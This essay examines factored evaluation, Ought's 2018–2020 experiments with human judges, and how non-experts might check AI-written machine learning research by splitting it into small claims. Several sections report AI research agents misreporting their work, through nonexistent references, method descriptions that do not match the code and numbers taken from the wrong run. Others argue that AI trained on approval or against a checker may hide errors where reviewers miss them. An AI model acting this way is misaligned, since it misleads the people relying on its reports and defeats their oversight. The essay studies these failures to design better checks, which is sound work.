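# Checking AI Research by Breaking It into Small Claims for Non-Expert Reviewers

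## Factored evaluation and the case for using it on AI research

Factored evaluation is a way of checking a complex piece of work by breaking the judgement into small questions. Each question goes to someone who sees only the part it concerns, so no single judge reads the whole work. A fixed rule then combines the answers into an overall verdict. Ought, a research nonprofit, began running experiments of this kind with human participants in March 2019 to learn how people could supervise experts, and eventually AI systems, that know more than they do.

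Ought hoped that judges entirely unfamiliar with a field would one day be able to spot-check complex arguments by its experts. Machine learning research produced by AI systems is now an obvious place to try this. The judges would be non-expert reviewers, careful people who could not have done the research and do not know the field's usual mistakes. Each would answer one small question about an AI-written result, and together they would reach a verdict that none of them could reach alone. Whether this can work depends largely on where the serious errors are. Separate checks can catch an error inside a single step, but they may all miss one that lies between steps or in the choice of what to study.

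### Too much research for too few experts

AI systems can produce research faster than experts can read it, and conference submissions are one measure of the load. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, set a deadline of 2 November 2026 for its 2027 edition, and its public list of submissions has 1,665 papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives about 800 for the 2025 and 2026 editions. That most likely means 800 each, since the organisers expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027. If so, submissions roughly doubled in a year and exceeded the forecast, even though the conference had just limited each author to five papers. The list doesn't show which papers were AI-written, but the organisers introduced the limit because AI tools now let people write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the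 area.

Machine learning conferences have grown faster still. By STOC's figures, submissions to ICLR, one of the largest, rose from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. To ration expert attention, ICLR now limits authors to 20 papers each, or one if they have never published at a major conference in the field. Single laboratories can also release hundreds of papers at once. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) describes OpenAI's release in October 2026 of 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts. About 42% of the main results have formal versions that a computer can check, and people have to check the rest. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran an automated error-finder on 11 OpenAI preprints and found mistakes in all of them.

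Graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of the work of peer review, unpaid, according to *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026). The AAAI conference tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people in one year to keep up with nearly 29,000 submissions. Many of the new reviewers presumably have little practice, though these figures do not measure skill.

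Some flaws take no research skill to catch. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, found ICLR 2027 submissions whose table captions label the results as simulated placeholders, to be replaced with real measurements before submission. Shah does not claim that AI wrote them. Most errors in AI research are probably harder to spot. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that training on human feedback pushes AI systems towards work that looks correct to human judges, so the remaining errors are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to notice them. They also expect AI systems to make mistakes that no human researcher would make, and that reviewers have therefore never learned to look for. If they are right, adding more reviewers of the ordinary kind would help less than one might expect, which strengthens the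 case for using reviewers differently.

### Splitting the work and splitting the checking

Factored evaluation is part of a wider idea called factored cognition, which Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines as breaking sophisticated learning and reasoning tasks into many small and mostly independent tasks. The demanding part is that the people or programs who handle the pieces "don't know the big picture", as Ought put it in 2018. Members of an ordinary research team also divide their work, but they talk to one another and usually know what the project is for.

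The idea has two forms. In factored generation, people split a task to complete it. In one of Ought's examples, a participant must list all the nouns in a sentence, and can give parts of the job to others and combine their answers. In factored evaluation, someone else has already done the task and people split the checking. The participant now sees two proposed answers, "dog" and "cat", and chooses the better answer to the question about nouns. For a machine learning paper, factored generation would have many people with little context each do a fragment of the research, while factored evaluation would leave the research to the AI system and divide only the review.

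Ought first worked on factored generation and gave four reasons for switching to factored evaluation in 2019. One was that it makes little sense to rebuild from small pieces an ability that experts already have. If an expert or a trained AI system can produce good answers, people should use those answers and put their effort into telling good ones from bad. This reason is stronger now that AI systems write whole papers.

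Ought also argued that checking an answer is often easier than finding it, using the example of Sudoku, where anyone can confirm a completed grid. The comparison makes research look somewhat easier to check than it is, because a Sudoku grid is correct if it satisfies a short, complete list of rules, and no such list exists for a machine learning paper. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where success has clear criteria and experts agree on it, from fuzzy ones, such as deciding what a paper's results imply. The Sudoku argument applies well to the crisp parts of a review but less well to the fuzzy parts.

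Newer evidence suggests that narrowing the question helps. Nie and colleagues had an AI model judge research-level mathematics, asking it either whether a whole solution was valid or whether one specific proposed error was real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. They measured how often the model ranked a good item and a bad one in the correct order, where 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on proposed errors. The judge was a model, not a person, and it saw the full solution both times. The result therefore supports asking narrow questions, but it doesn't show whether a judge can answer them after seeing only a small part of the work.

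Ought's next reason was that doing any interesting task by splitting it up produced enormous trees of subtasks. One remedy was to let experts summarise whole branches and let an adversary choose which branches to open up, to find where the splitting fails. Ought observed that this set-up was already close to factored evaluation. Switching to factored evaluation did not remove the difficulty, since the trees in Ought's evaluation experiments also grew large.

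The remaining reason was that factored evaluation can provide a reward for training. Factored generation gives an AI system examples of good behaviour to copy, but a system that cannot copy them exactly also needs a measure of how far off it is. Factored evaluation provides one by marking some outputs as better than others. This matters less for a reviewer with a finished paper, but it means a checking procedure could become a training target. A system trained against it would then have an incentive to produce errors that the procedure misses, which is what worries Bowkis and colleagues.

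### A running example

Suppose an AI research system reports that training method M makes a model better at judging maths solutions, meaning better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The example is invented, but it is specific enough to split up. Ought writes a result of this sort as a claim tree. At the top stands the root claim, which the reviewer finally accepts or rejects. Subclaims support it, and evidence supports each subclaim. Here the root claim is "training method M makes a model better at judging maths solutions", and it rests on four subclaims:

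- (a) The model trained with M scored 71.5 on the test, and the baseline, a comparison model trained without M, scored 70.0.
- (b) Both models used the same training data.
- (c) The test set does not overlap the training data.
- (d) The scoring code computes accuracy, the percentage of solutions that the model judged correctly.

Each subclaim rules out another explanation of the result. Without (b), the gain might come from better data rather than M. Without (c), the model might have memorised the answers. If (d) is false, it is unclear what 71.5 and 70.0 measure.

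A step is a single check of whether a claim follows from the subclaims or evidence directly beneath it. The example has five steps, one for each subclaim and one for the root claim. Ought's judges worked on film reviews, with quotations as evidence, and gave each answer as a probability from 0% to 100%. For a machine learning result, the judges' materials might look like this.

| Step | What the judge sees | What the judge answers |
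|---|---|---|
| (a) | Subclaim (a) and the lines of the results file that give the two scores | Given these lines, how likely is (a) to be true? |
| (b) | Subclaim (b) and the settings of both training runs, including which data file each one loaded | Given these settings, how likely is (b) to be true? |
| (c) | Subclaim (c) and the output of a search for test problems in the training data, with the closest matches | Given this search, how likely is (c) to be true? |
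| (d) | Subclaim (d) and the short piece of code that turns the model's verdicts into a score | Given this code, how likely is (d) to be true? |
| Root | The root claim and the four subclaims as plain sentences, with no files | If (a) to (d) are all true, how likely is the root claim? |

In Ought's design, each judge also sees rebuttals, counter-evidence from a second expert who has read everything. None of the judges in the right-hand column has read the paper. The judge for step (c) does not know how large the gain was, and the judge for the root step has to accept the overlap search without checking it. This isolation would let many people work at once without learning the field, but it also means that no one is responsible for noticing something odd about the study as a whole.

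Ought combined the answers using what it calls "weakest-link" semantics, which accepts the root claim only if judges find every step likely to be valid. Averaging the answers would be wrong here, because if the test problems leaked into the training data, the 71.5 is worthless even if the other subclaims are true. Nie and colleagues use the same logic in their error-finder, which rejects a solution as soon as it confirms one substantial error.

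### Measuring whether the checking works

Precision and recall measure how well such a procedure performs. Precision is the share of accepted root claims that are true, and recall is the share of true root claims that the procedure accepts. A false positive is a false root claim that the procedure accepts, and a false negative is a true one that it rejects. Suppose 40 of 100 AI-written papers have true root claims. If the reviewers accept 25 papers, and 20 of those have true root claims, there are 5 false positives, precision is 80% and recall is 50%.

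Ought prioritized precision first and recall second. The weakest-link rule fits this priority because it makes acceptance hard, but it lowers recall more as the tree grows. Suppose judges wrongly reject a sound step 5% of the time, independently of one another. A true result is then accepted about 77% of the time if it has five steps, but only about 8% of the time if it has fifty. Large trees therefore need very reliable judges, or several judges per step and a way to pool their answers.

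Nie and colleagues have the opposite worry, that the checker will reject valid solutions. Because these are rare in hard research problems, they first limit how many the checker may reject, and then try to reject as many bad ones as possible. Their priority differs because a human expert reviews the accepted candidates, so a false positive wastes the expert's time. If a non-expert's verdict is final, a false positive leads people to believe a false claim.

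Rarity also makes high precision harder to reach. Let p be the share of results that are true, r the recall, and s the share of false results that the procedure rejects. Then

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − s)).

If 100 of 1,000 results are true, a procedure that accepts 95% of the true results (its recall) and rejects 70% of the false ones will accept 95 true results and 270 false ones. Only 26% of the results it accepts will be true (its precision). To raise that to 91%, it would have to reject 99% of the false results. A method that performs reasonably well on a balanced set of true and false claims could therefore do poorly on a large volume of mostly wrong papers.

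### Five premises

A check on one component supports a modest statement. Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, rank kinds of verification on a ladder from a note on relevance up to independent replication and successful use. Checking a single theorem step, citation or assumption sits near the bottom, and entitles the checker to say only "I checked this component." The case for factored evaluation is that enough of these checks, properly arranged, entitle a reviewer to accept the whole result. That seems to need five premises:

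1. The result can be written as a complete set of claims.
2. Non-experts can judge each claim.
3. The judges will find a bad step at affordable cost.
4. No serious flaw lies only between steps.
5. The root claim is the one that matters.

The first premise is hard to satisfy because it requires a complete list, and a paper leaves much unsaid. For example, (a) to (d) don't include how many times the system trained a model before it got 71.5. Some current tools try to identify unstated assumptions. *PremiseCheck* (2026), a system for fact-checking peer reviews, has a language model rewrite a reviewer's comment as separate explicit and implicit premises, each a sentence that makes sense on its own. The wording of the list also matters because, as Eigner and colleagues point out, a passing check certifies only the statement given to the checker, which may differ from what the author claimed. In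 one of their examples, a formal translation that replaces "odd" with "prime" still passes.

Some steps are harder for non-experts than others. Step (a) requires reading two numbers, and step (d) requires a little programming. The root step looks simplest but probably requires the most knowledge of the field, since the judge must decide whether a gap of 1.5 points is enough to call one model better than another. Five steps are quick to check, but a full paper with its code and data could have hundreds, and an error will be caught only if someone checks the flawed step. Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, is one proposal for directing the judge to that step.

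A flaw between steps is an error that leaves the root claim unsupported although every listed step passes when checked alone. Suppose the judge for (b) sees that both runs loaded version 1 of the training data, while the judge for (c) sees that a search of version 2 found no overlap with the test problems. Both judges answer sensibly, but nobody has shown that version 1, which the models learned from, is free of test problems. Bowkis and colleagues describe a larger version of this problem, where a safety assessment goes badly wrong because its pieces of evidence share assumptions, even if no individual piece is wrong.

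The premise about the root claim concerns framing choices, which are decisions about what to measure, compare or ask, made before there are any steps to check. If the laboratory wants a model to check research proofs but the test consists of school exercises, the result can mislead the people who rely on it even when the root claim is true and every step is sound.

More careful lists, better instructions and more judges could fix many of the problems with the premises about completeness, judging single claims and cost. But adding judges who each see one step would not help with a flaw between steps or a badly chosen question, so the case for the method depends heavily on how common those problems are in AI-written research. Ought's own experiments, in which human judges tried the method on much simpler material, are covered first below, followed by the premises in the order listed.

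## Ought's experiments with human judges, 2018 to 2020

Ought's experiments ran from 2018 to the end of 2019. Ought began with factored generation, in which people split up questions to answer them, and later turned to splitting up the checking of answers. The early work gives some idea of how much time people lose when nobody sees the whole problem.

### Reading questions and programming puzzles

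In late 2018 Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions, about one a week. Each had seven to ten participants, who came from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an AI safety research group) and similar organisations. In all but one session they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. A participant opened one question at a time, usually had 90 seconds to work on it, and could pass parts of it to others as subquestions.

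One person working alone could answer an SAT question of this kind in 5 to 10 minutes. Groups that split it up needed at least one to two hours, so they solved only a few of the questions they tried. Ought thought the groups could have solved many or all of them with more time, and said that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It also suspected that the sessions had not yet reached the hardest part of the problem. The slowdown probably came from the splitting, since few of the participants, given where they worked, would have struggled with an SAT question.

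The 90-second limit made people work frantically, and Ought came to prefer limits on how much text a participant could read or write, such as 400 characters. Ought also introduced "oracles", people with full background information and unlimited time, who directly answered the subquestions the researchers would learn least from. The later experiments similarly used judges who could read only a little text and experts who had read all of it.

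From September to November 2018, Ought also tried passing work along a chain of people. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes how 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of math problems that people solve by writing code. One puzzle asks how many ways there are to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document of notes and a code editor, then handed over to someone who had not seen the earlier work. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a puzzle.

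After about 48 hours of combined work, the players had solved 4 of the 40 puzzles. (Ought's 2018 update gives slightly lower totals, 98 people and 47 hours.) This result probably makes the relay look worse than it was, because only 25 puzzles had chains of more than five people and the rest may have received less than an hour's work each. Some players also could not have solved the puzzles alone. Goldhaber, who led the project, later wrote that the trouble might have come from the choice of puzzles, the teams or the software, and that there was not much to conclude about factored cognition.

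One failure in the relay is more relevant to checking than the totals are. A one-line bug survived to the end of the longest chain, which had 41 players. The program kept a true-or-false flag for each digit, and the faulty line set the flag for a number's first digit to false. Someone who sees only that line cannot tell that it is wrong, because that depends on what the flags are for. Goldhaber and Evans say that players struggled to find the bug in ten minutes because of the problem's size and complexity. A player who commented on their post said that self-contained jobs, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, went well in ten minutes, but finding a bug often required understanding both the problem and the code.

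A context-limited judge could still catch such a bug in some cases. If the claim tree had included the subclaim "the flags record every digit used so far", a judge who knew a little programming could have compared it with the faulty line, though someone would first have had to think of that subclaim.

### The album-review game

When Ought switched to factored evaluation in 2019, it also introduced a new kind of task. It wanted to study how a weak judge could supervise experts who know more, so it created a knowledge gap by letting the experts read a text and withholding most of it from the judge. The text was an album review from the music magazine Pitchfork, and the judge had to say what the reviewer thought of the album.

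The game worked as follows:

1. Two experts read the whole review and each proposed an answer. One expert was honest, and the other was malicious and tried to get the judge to accept a wrong but plausible answer.
2. The judge could read at most 650 characters, which was never enough for the whole review, and could ask the experts up to six questions before choosing an answer.
3. Each question started a new game. Both experts answered it, and a different judge had to decide which of the two answers was honest, if necessary by asking further questions.
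4. The process ended when judges chose answers without asking anything more, and their choices passed back up to the judge who had asked.

The experts could say what they liked about the review, but they could not lie about quotations or where in the text they came from. The quotations were therefore evidence that both sides had to accept.

Ought acknowledged that it had not shown the method to work reliably, and its 2019 update gives no figure for how often judges picked the honest answer. One obstacle was the size of the trees. In an extreme case, participants asked 42 subquestions to answer one question about one album review. Over more than two months, 22 people worked on 195 separate assignments, and the judge at the top still had no answer to choose. Ought responded with Most Interesting Branch, a version in which the two experts agree to explore a single path through the tree and each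 yields to the other on the rest. This makes the game much shorter, but it relies on the honest expert knowing which path will expose the malicious expert.

People mostly didn't work out good ways of questioning the experts, though Ought had also expected that they would if they had clear rules, feedback and a wish to win. Many of their strategies fitted the rules of this game or the habits of Pitchfork reviewers too closely to be useful elsewhere. Ought concluded that a few people, preferably with a background in probability and logic, would have to work on strategies full-time. If that is right, non-experts may be able to answer the small questions in a review, but someone with more training will have to choose the questions.

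Another problem was that even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or a text. Ought decided to have several people do each piece of work and to combine their answers. It also planned to stop relying on players for strategies and to test simpler, single-layer trees first. One strategy from the game was to ask the experts at the start for a complete argument in a standard format, and then check it. The film-review study, which Ought published in January 2020, took this approach.

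### How the film-review study worked

In this study, an expert was someone who had read a full film review from Roger Ebert's website. Ought asked the expert to write a root claim about the review, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false, and then built a claim tree to support it, even if it was false. Ought treated the expert's judgement as the correct answer when scoring the judges.

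A different expert read the same review and supplied rebuttals, which had to be quotations from the review with no added explanation. The expert could rebut the root claim, a subclaim or a supporting quotation taken out of context.

Ought prepared each tree in three versions:

- At depth 0 the judge saw only the root claim, with no evidence.
- At depth 1 the judge saw the root claim with supporting quotations and rebuttal quotations.
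- At depth 2 some judges saw a subclaim with its supporting quotations, and others saw the root claim with the subclaims, which they had to assume were true. Both groups also saw rebuttals.

The judges gave probabilities and a written explanation. Ought made 51 trees and says it analyzed only the 49 with at least four judgments on every step. Of these, 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones. At depth 2, the 49 trees had 207 steps, or about four per tree, and 1,552 judgments, or about 7.5 per step.

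Ought used two settings to combine several judges' answers on a step. The first was which percentile of the answers to take as the combined answer. The 50th percentile is the median, while a low percentile gives more weight to the most sceptical judges. For example, if four judges answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. The second setting was a threshold that the combined answer had to exceed for the step to count as valid. Ought then used the weakest-link rule to reach a verdict on the whole tree.

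### What the judges achieved

Without evidence, the judges could not tell true root claims from false ones. Their median answer was 50% for both kinds, and when they had to choose true or false, they were right about 20 of the 51 trees. This check shows that the wording of the claims did not reveal which were true.

With evidence the results improved. For each depth, Ought looked for the settings with the highest recall among those with a precision above 80%.

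| Version | Percentile and threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | 72nd, 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Depth 1 | 30th, 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Depth 2 | 1st, 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Accuracy is the share of root claims, true and false, that the procedure classified correctly. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51 at depth 2. The rows for depth 0 and depth 1 each add up to 51 trees and the row for depth 2 to 49, although Ought describes the analysis as covering 49 throughout.

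The ratings of individual steps are some evidence that the judges noticed real faults. Using the 25th percentile of the answers, Ought found that 9 of the 25 trees with false root claims had a step rated below 25%, compared with one of the trees with true root claims. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. However, the other 16 trees with false root claims had no step rated that low.

### Why the figures are weak evidence

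The headline precision of 0.91 comes from only 11 accepted trees, 10 of them accepted correctly. One more false acceptance would have lowered it to 0.83. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 59% to almost 100%. Even that range is too optimistic, because Ought chose the settings after seeing data from the same trees it used to measure performance.

This can be misleading. The depth-0 judges saw no evidence, yet they had the best precision in the table, because the procedure accepted only two claims at the chosen settings and both were true.

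Other settings gave much worse results at depth 2. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, precision fell to 0.60 and accuracy to 0.59. With the median and a threshold of 75%, precision was 0.60 and accuracy was 0.55, only two trees better than rejecting everything. Ought reported that few settings gave both high precision and high accuracy. Moving the threshold from 23% to 29% while keeping the 1st percentile made little difference, so the best result wasn't purely an accident of one setting, but it does depend on a very low percentile.

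With seven or eight judges, the 1st percentile is close to the lowest answer anyone gave, so the best setting in effect gives every judge a veto. Each tree had about 32 judgments at depth 2, and a single one much below 23% was usually enough to reject the tree. This may have worked because the judges as a group were too trusting. Ought found that most steps had an average rating above 50%, even those with claims that the experts considered false, so averaging would have let more false claims through. But a veto becomes more likely as the number of judges grows. Ought did not hold that number constant, so some steps were more likely to fail simply because more people had judged them.

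The trees were also split evenly between true and false root claims. If only 10% of the root claims had been true, precision would have been about 54% at the best setting, and about 15% at the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. If most papers were wrong, the method's usefulness would depend on choosing the right settings in advance, which the study could not test.

These results don't show whether splitting the argument helped. At depth 1 each judge sees the whole of a very small argument, so comparing depth 1 with depth 0 mainly shows that people judge better with evidence than without it. The test of factored evaluation is whether depth 2 beats depth 1, and Ought could not distinguish the two, with 33 of 51 and 34 of 49 classifications correct. Depth-2 judges who assessed root claims also had an advantage, because they could see up to 600 characters of subclaims and rebuttals, while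 depth-1 judges saw up to 400 characters of quotations.

Ought also acknowledged other problems. The claims and trees were written by its own employees, who knew what the experiment was for. It changed the judges' instructions slightly during the experiment. Many judges worked on several steps of the same tree, so they may have picked up context they were not supposed to have, though Ought asked them about this and excluded answers from those who said they had. Ought called the analysis exploratory, which seems right.

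### What went wrong in the trees

Ought also went through the errors one by one, using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It reports nine false positives at this setting, but the precision, recall and accuracy it gives imply eight. Most of the trees had more than one cause of error.

Judges had trouble partly because the evidence was spread across the text. One false claim, in simplified form, was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The tree supported it with two quotations from the review, "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". A judge who sees only these quotations could reasonably take "kids" and "brats" to mean teenagers. But the reviewer means immature adults, as various details elsewhere in the review suggest, including that one of the activists is a college graduate.

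Ought describes the pattern with conditional probabilities. Let S be the false claim, q a short quotation that supports it and t the full text. Then

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

On its own, the quotation makes the claim likely, but the rest of the text makes it very unlikely. Rebuttals were supposed to supply the missing context, but they were limited to 200 characters. In some cases 300 characters would have been enough. In others the relevant details were scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and no short extract could have supplied the context.

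More careful judges would not have solved this problem. A judge who answers 60% after reading the two quotations has made no mistake, because the quotations support that answer. Judges can discover that the answer is wrong only if they see a rebuttal or more of the text.

A claim about a film banned in China failed differently. The root claim was that the reviewer was glad the film's political statement had reached a global audience despite the ban. Four subclaims supported it:

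- The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about how to interpret Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese communism.
- The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

Together these sound convincing, but none of them shows that the reviewer was glad the political statement in particular was spreading. The reviewer actually wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges missed this gap. The rebutting expert presumably saw it but could not point it out, because no quote could show that something was missing from the review.

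In this case, the judges could see both the subclaims and the root claim, and a sufficiently careful reader could have rejected the step between them without opening the review. The error was within a single step, and the judges missed it. Ought found that overlooking absent evidence contributed to eight of its nine false positives, and that excessive complexity within a step also contributed to eight. Ambiguous or figurative language contributed to three. This suggests that most of the errors arose at least partly within a step, which is mildly encouraging for factored evaluation, although the trees were so small that they left little room for faults between steps.

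Ought proposed making each step simpler and letting the second expert write rebuttals as claims with their own evidence. In the Chinese example, the second expert could then have claimed that no subclaim connects the reviewer's excitement to the political statement. These changes seem likely to help, but Ought had not tried them when it published the study.

There were also 12 false negatives, and in six of them the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. One reviewer spends a paragraph describing how a film portrays everyday rudeness. The paragraph as a whole makes clear that the reviewer likes the film, but hardly any single sentence does. Larger trees might capture this kind of evidence, as Ought hoped, but judges would have more steps to evaluate.

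Some of the errors are weak evidence about the judges' ability, because Ought decided on reflection that the root claim was not necessarily false in three of the nine false positives, and that its truth was ambiguous in five of the 12 false negatives. The study may therefore understate how well people can do when there is a clear right answer.

### How the programme ended

Ought hoped to try deeper trees and much longer texts, eventually including whole collections of books, but it does not seem to have done so with human judges. Ought (2020) says that it ended the factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and then built Elicit, a tool for forecasters.

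*Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) summarized the film-review study on the forum LessWrong. In a comment, the computer scientist Wei Dai asked whether this was the final update, since the experiments did not seem very conclusive and the promised follow-ups had not appeared. Wei Dai also asked what had happened and what it implied about whether approaches based on factored cognition could work, but nobody replied under the post.

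Andreas Stuhlmüller, one of Ought's founders, came close to an answer in Ought's *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in August 2022, though he was not replying to Wei Dai. He said that choosing the right task had been about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. When an experiment failed, the team could not easily tell whether the mechanism was at fault or whether a simpler task would have tested it better. He said the findings "seemed brittle" and depended heavily on assumptions about the task. The programme therefore ended without a clear positive or negative result, and its end shouldn't count as a refutation of factored evaluation. Still, a method that needs the right task, settings and strategies before it shows any benefit is risky to rely on for checking research.

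Ought kept working on splitting questions. By 2022 Elicit had become a research assistant, and Ought described it as an implementation of factored cognition with language models doing the small tasks. One example from the same session started with the question of whether a study was double-blind, meaning that neither the participants nor the researchers knew who was receiving the real treatment. That question splits into whether the participants and the researchers were blinded, then into whether there was a placebo, and finally into whether a particular paragraph states that there was one, which almost any careful reader could answer.

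### What carries over to machine learning research

The most important difference from machine learning is that Ought's judges lacked only the text. They knew how film and album reviews work, and could have judged most of the claims directly after reading the review for a few minutes, which is how the "experts" became experts. A non-expert reviewer of a machine learning paper can have the whole paper and still not know that a gain of 1.5 points may be noise. Ought's experiments therefore test whether people can cope with missing context, but provide little evidence about missing expertise, which later studies of human judges address more directly.

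The material was also easier in other ways. The reviews were about a page long, the trees had about four steps, and Ought had asked its experts for claims that a depth-2 tree could support well. Each claim was close to what the text said. Judges still disagreed widely, so they would probably disagree more about whether a set of experiments supports a conclusion.

The results also depend on who built the trees. About half the trees argued for false claims, so the builders were sometimes trying to mislead the judges. But they were colleagues following instructions, without long training in what these judges tend to believe. An AI system that has learned from human approval might be much better at writing subclaims that sound like support but aren't, as in the Chinese example. The judges also saw rebuttals from a second expert, who had read everything and whose task was to undermine every tree,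 whether its root claim was true or false. Checking an AI-written paper this way would require a similar expert, which may have to be another AI system.

Research does have some advantages over film reviews, because code, settings and results files are more exact than a critic's prose, and a short extract can be decisive. In the running example, suppose that both training runs list the same data file, but the script for method M silently drops some of the problems. The judge for subclaim (b) would see matching file names and reasonably conclude that both models used the same data. This resembles the case of the high-school activists, except that a rebuttal could settle the matter by quoting the one line of code that drops the problems.

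Missing evidence would still be difficult to handle. If the laboratory trained each model only once, no file may record this, and a rebuttal made of extracts would fail as it did for the film banned in China. An expert who could write "nobody repeated either training run" could tell the judge what was missing. A rebuttal format for research should probably allow such statements from the start and give access to a list of all the runs so that someone can check them.

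Writing the claim trees may be as hard as judging them. In eight of the 12 false negatives, mistakes by the people who wrote the claims, subclaims and quotations contributed substantially to the error. These writers were Ought employees who understood the method, worked from a single page and could choose their own claims. Someone turning a full machine learning paper into a claim tree has far more to read and must work with the claims the paper makes.

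## Turning a research paper into a list of checkable claims

Factored evaluation needs a list of claims before anyone can start checking. Each claim must come with enough evidence for a judge to assess it without the rest of the paper, and the list must include everything that the root claim depends on. Tools that audit AI-written papers now pair some types of claim with their evidence fairly well, but making sure the list is complete is much harder.

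### Four types of claim

Different types of claim have to be checked against different evidence. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra et al., 2026) proposes a standard called Chain-of-Evidence, which requires every claim in a research paper to trace back to a source through recorded links. The standard covers four types of claim, illustrated below using the running example about training method M.

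| Type | Example | What it must trace to |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | "Earlier work found that M reduces errors" | A real publication whose content matches the description |
| Numerical | "The model trained with M scored 71.5" | A recorded output, such as a log or a measurement |
| Methodological | "The scoring code computes accuracy" | The code that implements the method |
| Conclusion | "M makes a model better at judging maths solutions" | Numerical or methodological claims, through reasoning that someone can verify |

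Subclaim (c), that the test set does not overlap the training data, is hard to place because no line of code or results file records the absence of overlap. A reviewer can only trace the claim to the output of a search for overlap, so it is only as reliable as that search. Meng and colleagues say their list is not exhaustive. For example, it leaves out theoretical properties and qualitative observations because these are harder to check automatically.

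Meng and colleagues then audited 75 papers by five AI research systems, including their own, also called ScientistOne. The papers reported solutions to five optimisation problems in computing, such as how to spread language models across processors. The researchers re-ran each solution to see whether it reproduced the reported score, looked up every reference in scholarly databases, and had a language model compare each paper's method section with its code. They also checked for code that broke the rules of the task.

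For each of the other four systems, 5 to 11 of 12 scores matched, up to 21% of references did not exist, and 3 to 12 of 15 method sections described what the code did. Some scores didn't match because of missing files or random variation, so not all of the mismatches were false reports. All 12 of ScientistOne's scores matched, all 337 of its references existed, and 14 of its 15 method sections described what the code did. A good result was expected, since ScientistOne was the only system built to meet the standard and its designers also wrote the audit. The result still shows that an AI system can produce papers whose references and scores are easy to trace.

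One paper in the audit shows why each type of claim needs its own check. It reported a score of 3,311, only about 3% above the average from re-running the code, but the algorithm in its method section was largely made up. The paper described a fast approximation of the cost of each schedule, while the code ran the full simulator every time. A reviewer who checked only the score would have missed this mismatch.

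The audit did not check conclusions, and it tested only whether references exist. The standard requires more, because a real paper can fail to support the sentence that cites it. Meng and colleagues list both problems as open. The lack of a check for conclusions is a serious gap for factored evaluation, because the root claim of a machine learning paper is nearly always a conclusion.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

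Checking numerical claims can fail badly, even though they look like the easiest to check because a judge only has to find the number in a results file. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) shows this using papers from Into the Unknown, a benchmark in which nine AI agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent papers in the computational and physical sciences. An AI judge had passed only 21 of the 135 papers on research integrity. The most common failures were mismatches between the paper and the work behind it. Papers failed the check that their description matched their code 52% of the time, and the check that reported numbers were traceable 38% of the time. They failed checks for hard-coded values, a more blatant form of cheating, only 1% of the time.

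To see what was wrong with the numbers, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 of them from 18 papers by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, 158 came from the source the paper described, 47 came from a different source, and 6 had no source in the agent's files. After correcting for how they chose the sample, they estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers were real values in the wrong place. The rest were not necessarily invented, because an agent may have computed a value without saving it.

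One paper gave 0.9992 as the fidelity of its proposed method, but the value belonged to the baseline. Another reported an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57, but the only matching line recorded a running time of 1.57 seconds. Other papers reported a standard deviation as a mean, or one run's result as an average over several. Meng and colleagues found a similar problem in a paper that reported a score of 25.39 when its final solution scored 22.79. The higher figure came from a side experiment on a different version of the code.

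A check that merely looks for the value somewhere in the files accepts 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Large results files contain so many values that almost any number will match something. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that tests where a number comes from:

1. It finds every entry in the results files that rounds to the reported number.
2. It scores each entry by how many words its label and file path share with the text or table cell around the number in the paper.
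3. It repeats this for up to ten false values close to the real one. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
4. It certifies the number only if its best score is high enough and beats the score of every false value.

For example, one paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The checker found 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits" and certified the claim. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. This matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting, so the checker did not certify the claim.

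When the checker certifies a number, it is usually right: people judged 78 of 85 certified numbers to be traceable. However, it certifies only 34% to 39% of the traceable numbers, and most of the numbers it leaves uncertified are fine (57% in one sample and 72% in another). A weakest-link rule that treated "not certified" as "rejected" would therefore reject most papers whose numbers are all true. If the checker certified each true number 35% of the time, independently, a paper with five true numbers would pass about 0.5% of the time.

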